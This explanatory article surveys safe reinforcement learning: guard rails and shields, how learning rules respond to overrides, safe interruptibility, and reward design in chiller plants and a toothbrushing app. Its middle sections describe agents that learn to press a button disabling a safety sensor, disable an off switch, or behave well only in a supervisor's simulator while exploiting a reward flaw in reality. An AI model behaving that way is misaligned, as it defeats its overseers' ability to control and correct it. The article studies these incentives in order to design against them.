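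A robot's speed and position vary continuously, so engineers can't list every state as they could in the braking example. They can compute the largest safe set numerically, but Oh and colleagues note that this becomes impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions. Many safety filters instead check whether a trusted backup controller could still keep the robot safe after the proposed action. For the faster cart, the backup controller would brake, and the action would pass the check if the cart stopped before the door.

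Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, describe a filter of this kind for robots whose dynamics are not fully known. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction. The designers supply a simple backup controller and a "home" region in which it can keep the robot indefinitely. Before each step, the filter makes these checks:

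1. Predict where the robot will be after the policy's action.
2. Predict its path if the backup controller then takes over for a set number of steps.
3. Draw a region around each predicted position that is very likely to contain the true one.
4. Allow the policy's action only if every region lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the home region.

If a check fails, the backup controller acts instead. Its earlier steps passed the same test, so it should be able to bring the robot home.

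The risks at each step add up over a run, so with a tolerance of 0.0001 per step, the method guarantees at least a 90% chance of a safe run over 1,000 steps. This guarantee assumes that the margins of error are accurate. Early in training, the model had too little data for accurate margins, and the agents broke safety limits. By the end of training, Goodall and Belardinelli recorded no violations in any of the ten test settings. In seven of them, the method had the highest or joint highest return among methods with no violations.

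### What an ideal guard rail costs

Blocking actions might seem certain to reduce performance. Under the theorem that Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025, however, a perfect guard rail costs nothing relative to the best policy that is always safe. The theorem assumes the following:

- Every training run starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe forever.
- The environment doesn't change over time, and rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
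- A perfect guard rail exists, which replaces unsafe actions and no others, and it does not change over time.

The first part of the theorem is that the agent stays safe throughout training, whatever algorithm it uses. The second is that an algorithm guaranteed to converge without the guard rail also converges with it, as long as it still explores enough. The third concerns performance, and its proof turns on one equation. With $\phi(s,a)$ again standing for the action that goes ahead when the policy proposes $a$, let $Q$ be the return from an action followed by the best possible safe behaviour. Then

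$$\max_{a}\,Q\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)=\max_{a\ \text{safe in}\ s}Q(s,a)$$

The left side is the best the agent can do when it can propose any action to the guard rail, and the right side is the best it can do when it chooses directly among the safe actions. They are equal because the guard rail lets only safe actions through, and the agent can get any safe action by proposing it. This holds in every state, so the best return is the same in both problems. A policy whose return is within 0.1 of the best possible behind the guard rail is therefore also within 0.1 of the best safe policy's return.

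With a perfect door sensor, the cart can reach the best safe return of 5.2 by always proposing the short route, but this is less than the 6 it would earn with no guard rail. This loss is consistent with the theorem because the policy that earns 6 isn't safe. Similarly, the drone that was allowed no risk in the wind test earned less than those allowed a little, even though its shield may have been ideal for the no-risk rule.

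In their Safety Gymnasium tests, Oh and colleagues gave a simulated car two tasks. The first was to reach a goal while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall, and the second was to drive quickly round a circle without crossing a wall. They compared two guard rails that used the same learned fallback policy. One relied on a network's estimate of whether an action was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car came almost to a stop without an accident.

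The guard rail that simulated ahead was the only method with no violations across five random seeds on each task. The one that relied on the network's estimate had some, but fewer than either comparison method, a standard algorithm with no guard rail and a constrained algorithm. On the goal task, both guard rails led to about the same return as the standard algorithm. On the circle task, the car with the simulating guard rail learned faster and got a higher return than all the others, probably because it spent less of its training hitting walls.

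The tests support the theorem but cover only one simulated car and two simple tasks. The guard rail with no violations needed a simulator that could predict the car's motion at every step. It also relied on the car being safe once it stopped, whereas an aeroplane can't stop safely in mid-air. The fallback policy was trained for 2 million steps, while the researchers compared the task policies over 100,000 or 150,000. The car presumably had many accidents while the fallback policy was learning to avoid them, so the violations may have moved to an earlier stage of training. Those accidents would be harmless in a simulator but not on a real robot.

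Neither guard rail was perfect in the theorem's sense. A guard rail that lets dangerous actions through loses the safety guarantee, and training can make this worse because the policy learns to favour whichever of those actions earn the most reward. Blocking safe actions keeps the guarantee but lowers the best return available. The cart's false alarms reduce its return from 5.2 to 4.88 in this way.

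A guard rail can also be so restrictive that the policy has no influence. When Goodall and Belardinelli tested the filter on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for staying upright and for moving forward, the backup controller took over at every step. The robot never fell and collected the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but apparently made no progress. The home region was too small for the filter to certify any hop as safe.

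## How a policy adapts to being overridden

With a perfect door sensor, the hospital cart receives an average reward of 5.2 per trip instead of 6, because the guard rail sends it around the ward on a fifth of its trips. Suppose the loading bay has a button that turns the sensor off for one trip, and pressing it reduces the cart's reward by 0.3. Before each trip, the cart chooses whether to press the button and then proposes a route.

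If the cart presses the button and takes the short route, it earns 6 − 0.3 = 5.7. Training that maximizes return will therefore produce a policy that presses the button, and the cart will hit someone on 5% of its trips. This happens without any reward for disabling a safety device, because the guard rail lowers the cart's return by 0.8 per trip and the reward doesn't account for the collisions that the guard rail prevents.

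Other training methods would leave the button alone, even with the same reward and the same guard rail.

### When the executed action is not the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the Markov decision process to cover overrides. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one function to the standard model:

$$P_A(a\mid \pi,s)$$

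$P_A$ is the probability that action $a$ goes ahead in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without overrides, it equals the policy's own probability, $\pi(a\mid s)$. If the cart always proposes the short route when the sensor is on, $P_A$ is 0.8 for the short route and 0.2 for the long one.

The function depends on the whole policy, so it can describe a supervisor who tries the policy in a simulator before letting it act, or who inspects its network's activations. A guard rail that depends only on the state and the proposed action is a simpler case. The model also covers unintended changes, such as a damaged motor or errors from compressing a network to fit on a small chip.

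A policy can avoid overrides in two ways. It can steer towards states where overrides are rarer, for example by pressing an off button or staying out of a supervisor's sight. Langlois and Everitt say that a training method has an adversarial state incentive if it favours policies that do this. The policy can also change its choices so that they don't trigger the override, for example by behaving well only in the supervisor's simulator. A method that favours this has an adversarial policy incentive. Saunders and colleagues found in 2017 that an agent can learn to defeat a blocker that is a trained model.

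### What each learning rule computes

The most direct method, used by evolution strategies and genetic algorithms, is to try many policies and keep the changes that raise the total reward. The totals include the effect of every override, so this method produces both incentives. In the cart example, it selects a policy that presses the button, because pressing it gives a total of 5.7 instead of 5.2.

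Q-learning instead keeps its Q-values, or return estimates, in a table. After the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, the algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The function $P_A$ does not appear in this target. Overrides affect which entries the algorithm updates and how often, but not the values those entries approach. Langlois and Everitt prove that the Q-values converge to those of the same environment without overrides, provided the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often.

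When the sensor closes the ward, the cart executes the long route, so the return of 2 goes into the long route's entry. The short route's entry records only trips on which the cart took the short route, which all returned 6. The Q-learner therefore values leaving the button alone at 6 and pressing it at 5.7, so it doesn't press the button, although pressing would earn it 0.5 more per trip.

Sarsa, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action:

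$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

Normally $a'$ is the action the agent takes next, but when that action can be overridden, a programmer has to decide whether $a'$ is the action executed or one drawn from the policy. Langlois and Everitt call these versions empirical Sarsa and virtual Sarsa, respectively. Empirical Sarsa includes the detours in its estimate and values leaving the button alone at 5.2, so the cart presses it. Virtual Sarsa's estimate is 6, the same as Q-learning's.

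| Learning rule | Value of leaving the button | Value of pressing it | Presses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximisation | 5.2 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Q-learning | 6 | 5.7 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | 5.2 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | 6 | 5.7 | No |

Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but compares the current actions as if none of them would be overridden. It therefore has the state incentive but not the policy incentive. It may also never converge to a policy. In one counterexample, a supervisor replaces an action only if the policy picks it with probability 1. The action looks best while its probability is below 1, so learning raises that probability towards 1, but at 1 the action looks worse than an alternative.

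Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is currently following. Whether an algorithm is on-policy therefore does not explain the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa, contrary to what earlier researchers had thought.

### A supervisor with a simulator

Langlois and Everitt tested these rules on a task where the agent chooses between working in a simulation and working in reality. On 10% of runs, the agent gets the opposite of its choice. In the simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

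Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
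| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest policy that chose reality and completed both tasks would average 1.8. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa started with that policy because of how they broke ties, then moved to one that the supervisor aborted every time it reached reality. Empirical Sarsa learned that reality led to an abort and mostly stayed in the simulation, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation but exploit the flaw in reality, though it needed orders of magnitude more training data.

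Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring agents may be the best to have, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. This is an advantage during development. Once deployed, however, an agent that proposes a forbidden action on every trip is safe only as long as the guard rail works.

Four learning algorithms were also tested on two small grid tasks. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which random moves replace its chosen ones 90% of the time. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Ignoring overrides therefore helps when a supervisor causes them but is harmful when the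 agent causes them by damaging itself.

### Interruptions that should leave no trace

The research on Q-learning and Sarsa started with human interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the average reward for going outside is only 0.5. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important.

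One approach treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the environment. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as it should if nobody ever interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents, describes the aim as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

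Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Their corrected version of Sarsa, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action used in its update from the agent's policy, as virtual Sarsa does. Langlois and Everitt later extended the Q-learning result from interruptions that impose a fixed substitute policy to overrides that can depend on the agent's policy in any way.

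The proof requires the agent to keep exploring, which constant interruptions could prevent. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some interruptions fail at random and make these failures rarer over time. In one schedule they prove sufficient, the failure rate can fall as slowly as one divided by the logarithm of the number of steps, which is still about 7% after a million steps. A smaller numerator lowers this rate but also slows exploration. Missing some interruptions may be acceptable if the robot only gets wet, but not if the guard rail is there to prevent injuries.

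Ignoring interruptions is also wrong when they are predictable. If the hospital switched the cart off every night at 2 a.m., staff would want it to finish its deliveries first. Orseau and Armstrong point out that such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Which action gets the credit

The Q-learner doesn't press the button because the algorithm credits each return to the route the cart took. If it credited the proposed route instead, the short route's entry would include the detours and average 5.2, so the Q-learner would press the button. The single line of code that sets which action is recorded for training can therefore determine whether the agent learns to disable its guard rail.

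A designer could record the executed action for a supervisor's overrides and the agent's proposed action for damage that the agent should learn to avoid. Langlois and Everitt explain that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if the training record contained the action the agent chose instead of the random one that replaced it. This approach works for damage that alters each chosen action separately, but it can't describe a supervisor who reacts to the policy as a whole.

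Published advice differs on which action to record. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the action the shield chose, because otherwise the shield disrupts the link between actions and rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same advice for the critic, the network that estimates returns, because it would otherwise learn outcomes for actions that were never taken. But Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action, because they can learn only from actions the current policy chose. Off-policy algorithms can store either.

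Crediting either the proposed action or the executed action can be correct, depending on what needs to be measured. Crediting the proposed action measures what happens when the policy proposes it with this guard rail in place, which is useful if the guard rail is permanent, while crediting the executed action measures the effect of that action itself.

Crediting the executed action doesn't always remove the incentive to avoid overrides. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both the proposed and executed actions and trains its critic on the executed one, but it passes the next proposed action through the filter when estimating future return. Like empirical Sarsa's, its estimates therefore reflect any return lost to future overrides, so the agent would probably favour pressing a button that prevented them.

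### Putting the prevented harm in the reward

A large enough collision penalty removes the incentive to press the button under every learning rule. With a penalty of $c$, pressing the button and taking the short route earns $5.7-0.05c$. Leaving the sensor on still earns 5.2, because a perfect sensor prevents every collision, so pressing earns less when $c$ exceeds 10. Without a guard rail, the penalty had to exceed 80 before the cart stopped crossing the ward. A much smaller penalty is enough to deter pressing because the button gains the cart only 0.5, compared with 4 for the short route.

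The reward should penalise the harm that the guard rail prevents, even if the guard rail seems to make the penalty redundant. If the reward leaves out collisions, the guard rail's overrides only reduce the policy's return, and any policy that maximises return will avoid being overridden if it can.

The cart does have to experience the harm, or learn about it some other way. If it never tries the button in training, it has no collisions to learn from. Trying the button in a simulator would give it that experience without hurting anyone.

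Removing the sensor is unsafe even when the reward includes the penalty. With a perfect sensor, a policy that proposes the short route on every trip earns 5.2 whether the penalty is 0 or 1,000, because the cart never hits anyone. Without the sensor, the same policy crosses the ward every time and has a collision on 5% of trips. A Q-learner trained with the sensor does the same, because it learned its value of 6 for the short route only from trips on which the ward was empty.

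This also limits the theorem about Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt assume that overrides depend on the policy and the state, but the door sensor responds to something outside the cart's state. This makes no difference if the reward doesn't depend on collisions, because every short trip then returns 6. If the reward penalizes collisions, the trips that the sensor lets through aren't representative of all short trips. With a penalty of 100, the short route is worth 1 without the sensor, but the Q-learner still values it at 6.

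More training with the sensor off would correct that value, but the better route would still depend on the sensor. At a penalty of 100, the cart should propose the short route when the sensor is on and the long route when it is off. To do this, it needs an input that indicates whether the sensor is working, and training in both conditions. Otherwise, the hospital should stop the cart whenever the sensor fails.

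### Whether to penalise overrides

Designers can also reduce the reward each time the guard rail overrides the agent. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend this for policies that come to depend on the guard rail. An override is a warning before any harm occurs, and the size of the correction indicates how unsafe the proposed action was. In their drone experiments, a penalty proportional to the square of the correction worked best. They argue that the best policy would then never propose an action that the guard rail has to correct.

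This argument depends on the policy being able to tell when the filter would step in. If the cart could read the door signal, it would learn from any penalty for overrides to propose the long route when the ward was occupied. It would still earn 5.2, and it would avoid occupied wards even if the guard rail later failed. Without the signal, the cart can avoid overrides only by never proposing the short route. A penalty of $h$ per override reduces the value of proposing that route to $5.2-0.2h$, so when $h$ is above 16 the cart always takes the long route and its return falls to 2.

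Penalising overrides also makes the button more attractive, because pressing it turns off the sensor and so prevents overrides. With a penalty of 5 per override, leaving the sensor on earns 4.2, while pressing the button still earns 5.7. The collision penalty needed to deter pressing rises from 10 to 30.

Deducting a quarter of the collision penalty for each override would be even worse, though it might seem fair because each override prevents a quarter of a collision on average. The cart would then lose $0.05c$ per trip on average with the sensor on or off, and pressing the button would always gain 0.5 over proposing the short route with the sensor on. The penalty for overrides should therefore be small compared with the penalty for the harm, at least if the agent can disable the guard rail.

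### From tables to neural networks

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover algorithms that store a separate value for each action in each state. Neural networks instead share parameters between states, and they must estimate the values of actions that the agent has never executed. If a guard rail always blocks an action in some state, Q-learning gets no data on that action there, and the network's estimate could be wrong by any amount. This problem doesn't arise for the cart, because its sensor allows the short route on 80% of trips.

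Most deep methods for continuous control also don't use Q-learning's maximum. Many adjust the policy's action probabilities directly, like the early algorithm REINFORCE. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE on a task with three actions whose rewards are 1, 0 and −1, where the environment tends to execute whichever actions the policy gives low probability. The evolution strategy averaged 0.55 by favouring the worst action. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa favoured the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the two better actions and averaged −0.54, so it neither exploited the overrides nor ignored them. Langlois and Everitt leave the reasons as an open question, so it is risky to apply their results to REINFORCE's descendants.

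Tests of deep policies have mostly measured how well agents learn behind a filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) studied filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose such a filter limits the cart to 1 metre per second near a ward. Proposals of 1.5 and 3 metres per second both lead to a speed of 1 and the same reward, so training does not favour the milder one. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. It can slow learning with the filter on, and the policy may also keep proposing unsafe actions that take effect if the filter fails. Penalising the squared correction distinguishes the two proposals by deducting 0.25 for the first and 4 for the second.

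Researchers compared two ways of training with a filter. One treats the filter as part of the environment. The other builds it into the policy, so that the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the policy's proposed action changes the executed action. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, steering past obstacles, and heating a building cheaply. They used two algorithms: TD3, whose policy always picks the same action in a given state, and A2C, whose policy picks actions at random according to learned probabilities.

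For A2C, treating the filter as part of the environment and building it into the policy give identical updates. For TD3, the first approach usually worked better, because some runs with a built-in filter never converged. Adding a penalty for unsafe proposals fixed this. The built-in filter then matched or outperformed the other approach on every task, but took 3 to 12 times the computing time.

For A2C, penalties clearly helped on the pendulum and drone tasks and helped slightly on the heating task. They slightly hurt performance on the obstacle task, where the best route runs close to the unsafe region. The comparison is somewhat biased toward penalties because the main results use the best of four penalty weights for each task. On the pendulum task, larger weights could make TD3 perform much worse when the filter was part of the environment.

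Markgraf and colleagues also prove that, before any penalties, the best achievable return behind the filter is the same for both approaches. Both therefore aim for a policy that performs well with overrides, unlike Q-learning on the cart, which ignores them. By the reasoning in the cart example, a deep agent trained either way would have an incentive to turn its filter off if it could. Markgraf and colleagues' four tasks had no off switch, so their tests do not show how readily a deep policy would find and use one.

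An agent adapts in this way only while it is learning. Orseau and Armstrong note that designers could train a policy without interruptions, freeze it and only then start interrupting it. For the cart, this would mean training in a simulator. If the cart hasn't learned to press the button by the time its policy is frozen, it won't start later, however often the sensor sends it round the ward. But a policy trained without the guard rail has not learned to work with it, which caused the poor flying in the drone experiment.

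## Reward and guard-rail design in chiller plants and health apps

Designers can train a policy in a simulator and freeze it before release only if the simulator behaves like the real system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists reliance on accurate simulators among the limits on what reinforcement learning has achieved. Researchers from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, had no such simulator when they built an agent to run the cooling plants at two sites. The agent learned from records of the working plants instead, and retrained every day while running them (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*).

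A chiller plant cools the water that carries heat out of a large building. Its chillers, which are refrigeration machines, move the heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it outdoors. A rule-based controller normally decides which machines run and how hard. One of the two plants served several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

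The agent's reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in each five-minute step. On its own, this reward would be badly misspecified, because a plant uses the least energy when it is off. The team put everything else that the building managers cared about into limits:

- **59 limits on actions**, such as a maximum setting for a chiller's water temperature. These always had to hold, and the agent could check them in advance because it chose the settings itself.
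- **24 limits on later sensor readings**, such as keeping the supplied water at or below 45°F. The agent had to predict these readings, and the managers could tolerate small violations.

The team also considered penalties for breaking the second kind of limit, but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large they should be. A manager may know that the water shouldn't exceed 45°F without knowing how much energy is worth spending to avoid one degree of excess for ten minutes. Lagrangian training would learn such values, but it often breaks the limits while learning, and here that would have happened in occupied buildings.

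### One decision at the plant

At each step the agent read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, including the water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps. It had no policy network. Instead, it searched through candidates:

1. Generate about 100,000 combinations of settings that meet every action limit.
2. For each combination, have ten neural networks predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each limited reading will reach.
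3. Discard any combination whose pessimistic prediction breaks a limit. The pessimistic prediction is the networks' average, moved one standard deviation towards the limit.
4. Pick the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again after adding one standard deviation. On 5% of steps, try a promising but uncertain combination instead.
5. Send the settings to the building management system, whose own safety checks may change them before they reach the equipment.

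The ten networks start from different random weights, so they tend to disagree about situations that are rare in the data. In a made-up example with a limit of 45°F, the agent might compare three candidates:

| Candidate | Highest water temperature | Pessimistic value | Power | Pessimistic value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.8 ± 0.5°F | 45.3°F | 400 ± 10 kW | 410 kW | Discarded |
| B | 44.5 ± 0.2°F | 44.7°F | 410 ± 30 kW | 440 kW | Kept |
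| C | 44.0 ± 0.2°F | 44.2°F | 420 ± 10 kW | 430 kW | Chosen |

Candidate A has the lowest predicted power and would probably stay within the limit, but the agent excludes it because the networks' predictions of its temperature vary too much. The agent normally adds the standard deviation to the predicted power, which favors C over B because the predictions of C's power use vary less. On an exploring step it subtracts the standard deviation instead, so B scores 380 kW against 410 kW for C and becomes more likely to be chosen. Candidate A remains excluded because the limits also apply to exploring steps.

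This filter works only if the networks have learned what the settings do, and the early networks often made predictions that didn't depend on the settings. The old controller had followed fixed rules, so many settings hardly varied in its records, and a network could predict well from the other measurements alone. A filter built on such a network would pass nearly all candidates or reject nearly all of them. Luo and colleagues found the fault by testing the networks on relationships that engineers already knew, such as two chillers using more energy than one when little cooling is needed. They fixed it partly by training only on data collected while the agent was in control, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much.

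Looking fifteen minutes ahead was also not enough for deciding how many chillers to run. A chiller must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, the agent would have to predict whether the others could meet the cooling demand for that long. The team wrote rules by hand for this decision and left the other settings to the agent.

The old controller ran the plant by default and took over if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no acceptable action. The research team and Trane could each turn the agent off, and someone at Trane had to flip a switch before it could resume.

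### Limits that nobody had written down

Building managers can easily judge whether a situation is acceptable, but they had never had to list all their rules in advance. The team drew up the list with them and Trane, and some entries were complicated. For example, one temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some of which the managers had chosen and some that changed over time.

Some limits conflicted. Suppose one rule requires a water flow of at least 1,500 gallons a minute whenever two pumps are running, a second caps the flow at 1,400 when little cooling is needed, and a third requires two pumps to run at all times. Each might look reasonable alone, but no setting satisfies all three when little cooling is needed. The engineers discovered such conflicts when the agent returned no action, and then had to work out with Trane which limits were necessary.

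Other limits were too tight. The old controller sometimes broke them, taking actions the agent would have chosen if the limits had allowed it. The team found these cases by regularly comparing the two controllers' decisions, and relaxed the limits with Trane's agreement. This check is sensible and takes little effort, but it only finds limits that are too strict. A missing limit wouldn't show up in the same way, because the agent could use the extra freedom to save energy without breaking any listed rule.

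The limits on readings also depended on the sensors' accuracy. In one case, a chiller's internal thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45°F and saved energy. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it was if the supply thermometer was right. If that thermometer had read 2°F too low, the agent would have learned to supply water at 47°F while the thermometer showed 45°F.

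### Savings on alternate days

The team measured the savings by alternating daily between the agent and the old controller for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after each handover because the plant might still be responding to the previous controller. A few cool days under the agent's control could have looked like a saving, so they grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load and compared the controllers within each group. They then averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

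The agent used about 9% less energy than the old controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept the sensor readings within their limits about as often. The engineers had tuned the old controller before the trials, so the savings might be larger compared with an ordinary plant. The agent saved less when the weather was hot and the load high, probably because it has few choices when the machines are running near full capacity. The trials ran as the weather was changing between warm and cool, so a building with long, hot summers might save less over a year.

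The savings cover only the energy used by the plant, which is all the reward counted. Warmer water saves energy at the chillers, but fans elsewhere in the building may have to move more air to provide the same cooling. This would be what Pan and colleagues call a scope error, although the limit on water temperature restricts its size.

Luo and colleagues could not test any of their safeguards separately. Each comparison would have required running two versions of the agent side by side through enough different weather, and the trials were too short. The energy savings grew over time, and they suggested more data, software fixes or cooler weather as the cause but could not tell which. The results therefore support the arrangement as a whole, including the engineers' continued repairs, but not any single part of it.

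### Later work in data centres and hotels

Others have since reported larger savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 deployment by Zhan and colleagues in a working data centre, where an agent trained on stored records cut energy use by 14–21%. It also cites a 2016 claim that neural-network recommendations had cut Google's cooling energy by 40%. Critics faulted that claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

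The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that first learned by imitation and then ran with a guard rail that corrected its actions. This controller broke temperature limits far less often than one that relied on reward shaping, and it still saved substantial power.

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built an agent for hotels that sets how far each cooling valve opens. Its reward gives comfort a weight of 0.4 and energy a weight of 0.6. The comfort penalty is zero within 0.5°C of the target temperature and reaches its maximum of 1 at 2°C from the target, so an uncomfortable room can lower the reward by at most 0.4 per step. If the reward also included a bonus of more than 0.4 for low energy use, the agent would earn the most by shutting the valve and letting the room heat up. Ali and colleagues therefore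 give no bonus for low use and only penalise energy above a target.

The cap on the comfort penalty also creates a problem, because the agent is penalized no more for a room that is 5°C too warm than for one that is 2°C too warm. In one simulated training run, the room was more than 2°C too warm for between 11% and 51% of the agent's steps, and cooling it slightly at those steps did not reduce the penalty.

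A hard-coded guard rail stops the valve from moving more than 10 percentage points every five minutes. This prevents sudden jumps, but the agent could still close a fully open valve within 50 minutes. A separate rule takes control away from the agent if it breaks its limits 60% of the time, which seems lenient.

Since September 2026 the agent has run in shadow mode on 104 units, where the software records its advice but never acts on it. This can expose bad advice before it makes anyone uncomfortable. For example, the advice swung between extremes on one type of unit that the policy had not trained on. But shadow mode can't show how the rooms would have responded, and Ali and colleagues say they have not yet established any savings.

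### A reward for brushing teeth

A building manager can specify a maximum water temperature, but it is much harder to say how many reminders a person will tolerate before ignoring them. The designers of Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, used the reward to address the risk that people would start ignoring its reminders.

Twice a day for 70 days, an hour before the user's normal brushing time, the app's algorithm decides whether to send a prompt. A prompt might offer feedback on earlier brushing or a chance to win a gift. Sensors in an electric toothbrush record what happens next. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the reward as brushing quality minus a cost:

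$$R=Q-C,\qquad Q=\min(B-P,\ 180)$$

Here $B$ is the brushing time in seconds and $P$ is the time spent pressing too hard. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap of 180 stops the algorithm from encouraging people to brush too long. The designers wanted to include how evenly people brushed, but the toothbrush recorded this in only about 82% of sessions in a pilot study.

The cost $C$ is there because the algorithm is a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that considers only the immediate reward of each action. The designers chose it because each user provides only 140 noisy data points and the software has to run reliably without supervision. An algorithm that looked ahead would send a prompt only if

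$$\mathbb E[Q\mid\text{prompt}]-\mathbb E[Q\mid\text{none}]\ >\ \mathbb E[V(s')\mid\text{none}]-\mathbb E[V(s')\mid\text{prompt}]$$

where $V(s')$ is the best total the user can still achieve from the next state. The left side is the immediate gain in brushing, and the right side is what the prompt costs later by making the user less responsive. A bandit treats the right side as zero, and $C$ is a rough replacement for it.

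With the weights that the designers planned to use, another prompt would cost the following:

| User's average brushing quality over the past week | Recent occasions with a prompt | Cost of another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Up to 50% | 0 |
| 111 or less | 50–80% | 0 |
| Over 111 | 50–80% | 100 |
| 111 or less | Over 80% | 100 |
| Over 111 | Over 80% | 200 |

A penalty of 100 is severe, because a prompt is then worth sending only if it adds more than 100 seconds of good brushing, which is most of a recommended session. The penalty therefore works almost like a limit on the number of prompts, and the limit is stricter for people who already brush well.

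### Choosing the weights in simulation

Experts set the thresholds in the table, and the designers used simulations to choose the two weights for the penalties. The designers had brushing records from 13 people who had never received prompts, so they built a simulated user from each person's habits and made up the effect of a prompt. If a simulated user received too many prompts, later ones lost 20%, 50% or all of their effect. The effect recovered after a week if the prompts had become less frequent.

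For each pair of weights, Trella and colleagues simulated 100 trials with 72 users each. They scored the results by the total brushing quality of the average user and of the user at the 25th percentile, so that gains for keen brushers couldn't hide poor results for the rest. Having no cost gave the worst result on both measures, whichever loss of effect they assumed. Costs needed to be higher when users tired more severely. The extra cost for good brushers didn't help the worse-off group, who rarely brushed well enough to incur it. The designers chose a middling value of 100 for both weights.

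The simulated users tired of prompts at exactly the thresholds the penalty used, which favoured the penalty. The simulation shows that the penalty helps if people behave as the designers assumed. If real users tire after fewer prompts, or for other reasons, the same weights might not help much.

### Safeguards during the trial

The chiller engineers could adjust their software and limits as they went along. The Oralytics team had much less freedom, because US rules for publicly funded clinical trials required them to register their design in advance, and changing the algorithm midway would have made the results hard to replicate. They therefore had to decide beforehand what would happen when something failed. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, describe three fallbacks:

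- Each morning the system produced a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, so a phone that missed an update could follow its previous schedule.
- If the system couldn't compute a schedule, it decided each prompt by the toss of a coin.
- If new data were missing or malformed, the system stored them but did not learn from them.

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and used all three fallbacks. The algorithm's servers went down for two days in November, affecting 23 participants, and for two days in January, affecting 24. During these outages, the participants' phones kept using their old schedules.

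The first fallback had the side effect of giving the least personalised prompts to people who ignored the app, though they may have needed personalisation most. A phone fetched a new schedule only when its owner opened the app. The later part of each schedule relied on guesses about the user's recent behaviour for two weeks and on coin tosses after that.

The algorithm also had limits on its behaviour in normal operation. It always kept some chance of sending a prompt and some chance of not sending one, partly so that researchers could later compare the two. Staff checked every day whether anyone had received too many or too few prompts. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, sorted possible faults into three levels of severity:

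| Level | What the fault threatens | Case in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Participants' experience or the scientific value of the data | None caused by the algorithm by spring 2024 |
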